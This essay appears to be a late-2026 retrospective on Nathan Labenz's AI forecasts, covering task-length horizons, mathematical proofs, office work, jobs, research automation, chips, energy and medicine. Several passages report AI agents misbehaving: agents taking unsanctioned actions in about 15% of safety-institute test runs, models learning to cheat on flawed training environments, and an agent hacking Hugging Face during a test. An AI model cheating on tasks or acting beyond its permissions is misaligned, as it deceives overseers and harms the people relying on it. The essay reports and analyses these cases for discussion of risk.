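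These figures are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for much unsupervised work. GPT-5's horizon fell from over two hours to 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 40 hours could actually be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Even 17 hours would be slightly more than Labenz predicted.

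Equal multiples of task length also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but Labenz's forecast began at two hours, above that 2-to-30-minute range.

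If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a quarter's worth of work around the end of 2027. The stopping point Labenz hopes for would have to arrive within about a year.

### Proofs and office work

AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. Labenz was impressed in 2025 by a 25% score on FrontierMath. By September 2026 the best models had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. That month OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which its agents had found in 88 hours. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. Labenz had predicted that by 2027 or 2028 everyone would see that AI was making important contributions to science. In mathematics that happened early, and GPT-4's lack of eureka moments now looks like a limit of that generation of models.

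It's less clear what these proofs imply for other work. In September 2025, Labenz had suggested that the IMO results showed progress beyond easily checked answers, because contestants have to write whole proofs. Mowshowitz, who had never qualified for the IMO but could usually follow stronger students' solutions, replied that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Software can now check proofs, which strengthens his point.

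Software has a similar divide. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on programming tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking. METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

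In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

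A model could fail this test and still be powerful AI in Labenz's sense, because Epoch's researchers are specialists and he requires only that AI beat the vast majority of people. The test also covers just one organisation, but it supports Zhang's objection because the models fell short mainly in judgement, which is hard to score. Labenz had said that developers could get there in most fields and that it "just takes more time". By December 2026 he had been right about how fast agents would improve on tasks with a clear result, but it was still unclear whether he would be right about work that is hard to score.

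### Handing work to agents

In October 2025, Labenz imagined a future in which the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling, while RL keeps producing new kinds of bad behaviour that developers reduce but never quite eliminate. Someone relying on such an agent might get two weeks of work for $100, with perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent would seriously turn on them.

He meant that number as an illustration, and later tests suggest it may be far too low. In August 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM*, Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI discussed results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents did something unsanctioned in about 15% of 122 test runs. One of those incidents was egregious. Gleave cautioned that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which makes cheating more likely.

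That week Labenz proposed speed limits for agents, measured in actions per minute, because the people and systems meant to track them can't keep up. He also said that Claude was promoting the show from his Twitter account and that "I'm not reviewing those tweets," though people had complained about the slop the day before.

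## What he expects for AI research, jobs and society

Labenz's most specifically dated forecast is about jobs. In October 2025, introducing his conversation with Torenberg on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the effects on the labour market would be "undeniable" by 2027 or 2028. He didn't say how many job losses or what unemployment rate would count as undeniable. Torenberg recalled that Labenz had given a figure of something like 50% of jobs about a year earlier, and asked whether he still thought so. Labenz gave examples but no percentage.

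### Which jobs he expects to go first

Most of those examples depend on whether people would buy more of a service if AI made it cheaper. Hardly anyone wants more accounting than they are required to have, so Labenz expects accountants to be among the worst affected. Software may be different, as he had already argued in 2023, because companies might want 10 or 100 times as much of it.

He applied the argument to customer service. Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, was resolving about 65% of customers' requests, up from 55% three or four months earlier. That leaves 35% for people, so a company would need nearly three times as many requests to keep all its staff busy. At 90% it would need ten times as many, and Labenz couldn't imagine customers having that many problems. He counts every request as the same amount of work, but the ones an AI can't resolve probably take longest,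 so staffing should fall by less than these percentages.

The AI may also give better service, because it replies while the customer is still looking at the screen. Waymark's staff usually replied within two minutes, but by then the customer had moved on to something else. By the time the customer wrote back, the employee had too, so even simple problems could take half an hour.

Labenz had also been working with a company that had just won a contract to use its AI to audit about a million transactions a year for a state government. The paperwork included scanned and handwritten forms, and he said the AI "just blew away" the people who had done the job before. He was confident the state would not find ten times as many transactions for those people to audit, but he could imagine it keeping them on with nothing to do because nobody could bear to fire them.

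He expected the four or five million professional drivers in the United States to lose their jobs more gradually, because the vehicles have to be built first. He told Torenberg that there would be fewer engineers in five years. He thought the very best might still be irreplaceable, but said he would be surprised if AI couldn't build an ordinary web or mobile app faster and more cheaply than a middling developer. In 2023 he had declined to give any timeline for job losses.

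### Jobs and adoption by December 2026

Headlines at the time seemed to support him. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reported more than 150,000 layoffs in the United States in October 2025, the worst October in over two decades, and about 50,000 of them were attributed to AI. It cautioned that it was too soon to tell how much AI was to blame. Arizona State University put unemployment at about 4.6% that November, up from 4.0% or less in early 2023, and noted that some analysts thought companies were using AI as cover for other economic troubles.

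Later evidence makes that suspicion look reasonable. At a Stanford summit in March 2026, the economist Erika McEntarfer said that unemployment was rising much more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest, according to Stanford (2026). The slowdown in hiring had mostly hit manual work. If AI were the main cause, the most exposed occupations should have been hit harder. In July, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory argued that AI had not materially raised unemployment, which then stood at 4.2%, according to The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026). McCrory works for a company that sells AI, but McEntarfer, who does not, broadly agrees with him.

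So the effects were not undeniable by December 2026, though Labenz's forecast has up to two years left. The national unemployment rate is also a poor measure of the changes he described, because a call centre that stops replacing people who leave can shrink by a third without laying anyone off.

Labenz had also expected companies to take a long time to adopt AI. He told Torenberg that if AI stopped improving that day, companies could still automate 50 to 80% of work over the next five to ten years, but that it would be "a real slog". Somebody would have to sit with employees, ask why they handled one case differently from another, and write down their reasons, because those habits aren't in any model's training data. In The Cognitive Revolution's *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, he gave a similar estimate for most cognitive work and added "probably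 longer", since he tends to underestimate how long implementation takes. In January 2025, he had already said that adoption was slower than he expected.

It's hard to see how that slog could produce undeniable effects by 2027 or 2028. The forecast seems to depend either on jobs where companies can use AI with little setup, such as answering phones, or on new models that need much less setup. Labenz's best guess was that such leaps would keep coming. As in 2023, he argued that AI can spread much faster than older technologies, this time comparing it with electricity, which took about 60 years to reach nearly every American home.

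But a better model doesn't help much if people use it badly. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Labenz accepted the result but didn't think it generalised. The programmers were using older models on large, mature projects they knew very well, and most were new to the tool. METR's staff had to remind some of them to show the AI the relevant file, which he thought users should learn in their first hour. He also suspected that people had started the AI and then switched to social media. These criticisms are fair, but many offices are also full of experts who work with complicated old systems and have little practice with AI.

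In the February 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dufallo said that economists tend to point to bottlenecks and expect technology to spread more slowly than other people do. Labenz is closer to them than he may sound. He told Torenberg that a lack of leadership, or simply of will, might be holding many places back. He differs mainly in expecting better models to get around slow organisations.

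### Always another bottleneck

The thinking behind that slower view is what economists call O-ring theory, in which a complicated process is only as good as its weakest step. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If AI did nine tenths of the work on a project instantly, while people took as long as ever over the last tenth, the project would go ten times faster, but further progress on the AI's share would not make it any faster.

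CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, ran into this disagreement at its closed workshop on what would happen if AI automated AI research. The participants reached no consensus, and CSET's report *When AI Builds AI* concluded that such automation was a major source of potential strategic surprise, according to *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a February 2026 live show from The Cognitive Revolution.

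Labenz described the workshop to Zhang and Dufallo that month on The Cognitive Revolution and warned that he might not have every detail right. Some participants thought automation would make researchers a bit more efficient. Others thought the field would go from perhaps 10,000 people working at its frontier to the equivalent of 10 million, and that nobody could easily control what followed.

More evidence hadn't brought the two sides together, because each could explain it away. People who believe in bottlenecks respond to each new AI ability by pointing to what AI still can't do, while their opponents respond to its failures by saying that it couldn't do basic arithmetic a couple of years ago and now solves open problems in mathematics. Dufallo wondered whether the two sides were just picturing different levels of AI. Labenz thought that was part of it, but he had also heard people grant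 that an AI could design good experiments and then insist that something else would slow it down.

He found "faith" in that position, although he said he didn't want to be unfair to it. He replies that AI's past weaknesses kept disappearing and that nobody has identified a lasting barrier. He is less patient with people who feel that humanity can't lose because it is the main character, an attitude he calls "plot armor". He pointed out that humans drove many other species to extinction, often by accident.

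The reply works well against doubts about what models can learn, but less well against bottlenecks outside the model. A clinical trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and AI's progress from arithmetic to research mathematics doesn't show how to shorten that wait. Even if the bottlenecks are temporary, two or three in a row, each taking a few years to clear, would make 2028 too early.

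### AI that does AI research

Labenz is least willing to make predictions about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He has worried about it for some time. In October 2025 he cited an OpenAI test in which o3 could make roughly 40% of a set of code changes that the company's research engineers had made, up from a few per cent for earlier models. He responded with "yikes" and disliked the idea of a company going from a few hundred research engineers to an unlimited number overnight.

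In February 2026 he said that the leading companies expected to create this kind of loop within a couple of years and that "nobody really knows where that goes". He was unhappy that a few fairly small and, in his view, ideological companies were making the decision. He describes himself as a lifelong libertarian and would let chatbots give medical advice, but he wants governments to restrain experiments that the developers themselves call dangerous.

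In August 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's highlights from AI in the AM, Labenz's co-host Prakash Narayanan described a Time magazine report on Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. According to Time, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had met its own benchmark for an automated research intern. Given an idea for an experiment, Astra could write it into OpenAI's code, run it and return the results. It could also take a paper and do work that used to take a researcher a week.

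Both camps from the CSET workshop could find support in that account. A week of a researcher's work is a lot to hand over, but somebody gave Astra the idea or paper it started from. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so a model that works like a good intern doesn't show that the research loop can run without people. The description also came from the company that built the model.

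Labenz said that week that he had "some real qualms" about recursive self-improvement, because a model that has learned to cheat might end up training the next one. AI companies buy many of their RL environments, the practice tasks on which they train models, from small suppliers. On the same show, he read out a post by someone who claimed to have worked for one of these suppliers and called nearly all the environments "rushed and vibe coded". If the scoring is flawed, models learn to cheat, and heavier training strengthens the habit.

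He still bet that developers could bring the cheating under control fairly soon. But he thought they should keep people involved in AI research for longer than their published timelines suggest, and he asked his guests from Inherent Laboratories, which is also trying to automate research, about this. Damon Falck replied that the company never expected to hand everything over to the agent. If the larger developers decide the same, progress will be slower than an unsupervised loop might allow. Labenz's expectations for the economy could still hold, since he thinks RL can probably meet them without such a loop.

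### Chips and energy

Zhang and Dufallo also asked which physical shortage was most likely to stop progress, and Labenz chose chips over energy. Besides a possible attack on Taiwan, which he regards as a tail risk, he described two ways a chip shortage could limit AI. Companies might be unable to train larger models, or they might train a very capable one and then lack the chips to run it for everyone who wanted it. In the second case the technology would exist but the economy would hardly change. He was somewhat reassured that new American chip factories seemed to be doing at least as well as expected.

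He considers energy a political problem. A leading AI chip draws about as much power as a microwave oven, he said, and answering one question takes roughly as much energy as running the microwave for a second. He agreed that total demand was growing and would become a bottleneck if nobody could add capacity. But China and the Gulf states were building power plants very quickly, and he thought the Gulf's construction was a large part of why the United States was making AI deals there.

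The microwave comparison fits a person asking a chatbot a few questions better than it fits an agent that works all day. A political limit can also last as long as a physical one. Labenz himself cites nuclear power as a technology that could have supplied cheap, low-carbon electricity for decades but didn't because accidents scared people.

In August 2026 Narayanan asked Labenz whether opposition to data centres might usefully slow AI down. Labenz was against it. He had once thought Sam Altman's talk of $7 trillion of data centres sounded like a lot, but his own AI use kept rising and he now suspected Altman was right. He feared that if companies stopped building, the remaining capacity would go to the most profitable uses and ordinary people would be priced out.

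### Work, access and medicine

Labenz has expected since 2023 that society will need a new social contract, but he has never said much about its terms. Around the start of 2025, in a question-and-answer episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had asked people he knew whether they would keep their jobs if they could have the money anyway, and they overwhelmingly said no. He therefore doesn't worry much about people losing meaning, and he imagined the working week shrinking to four days, then three, then two. He said this would go well only if people believed their needs would be met, and that otherwise they would fight to keep AI out.

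He thought the technology for abundance was very likely to arrive, but the social contract was much harder to predict. He thought teachers' unions might keep AI out of classrooms and doctors might keep it out of hospitals, so that people would have wonderful video games while scarcity persisted everywhere else. By August 2026 he said he was "not that afraid of labor market disruption" and didn't consider the need for a new social contract a reason to slow down.

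David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, is much more afraid of it. He argued on The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that humans may stop being needed as producers or as consumers, and that the danger is starvation rather than boredom. This is a serious problem for Labenz's view. Workers have usually won a share of new wealth partly because employers needed them, and Labenz doesn't explain who would make sure they kept that share once employers no longer needed them.

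Governments already have a fair idea of how to respond to a less drastic disruption. Edwards, the economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist’s case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, would overhaul unemployment insurance and healthcare and pay for people to move to new opportunities. Edwards considers this a question of political will, and points out that the country has already chosen not to help many people who are out of work.

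On the Existential Hope podcast, Labenz said he would like good medical advice and a personal tutor to be available to people whatever their means. He recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else, and said he would like expertise to work that way. He didn't expect complete equality, since some very powerful systems would probably remain out of most people's reach.

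His largest hope is for medicine. Introducing the February 2026 interview, he called it "obviously extremely exciting" that people might cure the majority of human diseases in the next decade. He presented this as a prospect, not a firm forecast. One of his favourite signs of progress is an MIT group's use of specialised biology models to create new antibiotics that work on resistant bacteria, though the drugs still have to go through trials. He also mentions how much AI helped him understand his son's cancer. That is good evidence that AI can widen access to expertise, but the AI was explaining treatments that people had already discovered.

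Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer at the company Noetik, explained on the February live show why cures may come more slowly. A computer can check a proof in moments, but a drug's toxicity can take seconds, months or years to appear, and may depend on the dose or the species. Mahajan compared training an AI on such results to training it to write bestsellers when each attempt takes 18 months to score and the score doesn't show what went wrong. Tens of thousands of PhD students already produce good ideas that nobody can afford to test, and Mahajan put the failure rate of cancer trials at 97%.

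Mahajan expects AI to transform the field eventually, and hopes that models trained on large amounts of data from real patients will better predict which drugs will work. But if testing is the slow step, having many more new ideas won't lead to cures for most diseases within ten years. The bottleneck argument is stronger against this hope than against any of Labenz's others.

### How it might turn out

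Labenz puts his p(doom) at 10 to 90%, a range so wide that it hardly counts as an estimate. He told Zhang and Dufallo that a friend had once advised him to argue less about the number and more about what people could change it to. Duvenaud puts the risk at around 80%, within Labenz's range.

He has nevertheless become a little more optimistic. When he began reading Yudkowsky, he thought the danger was a small, extremely rational program that pursued some goal without understanding what people value. Today's models understand human values better than he had expected, and he would sooner trust Claude with his email than an assistant he had interviewed a couple of times. He also thinks one system is less likely to suddenly outclass all the others, because powerful models still require enormous computing power. He hopes that several imperfect protections, such as monitoring, more secure software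 and preparation for pandemics, will together be enough.

Dufallo objected that the old fear was about agents pursuing goals, and that RL is now producing such agents. Labenz called this "a pretty good argument" and said he didn't want anyone to think he wasn't taking it seriously.

Six months later he had a specific disaster in mind, an AI agent getting somebody to make a real virus. An agent had hacked the company Hugging Face during a test that summer, and he saw no reason to be confident that a similar agent with a biological task couldn't have done this. He told Narayanan that he wanted the industry to slow down because "we're wise", not because "we're timid". In the same answer he said people should be excited about AI, and mentioned that his son, who had nearly died, had gone back to school that day.
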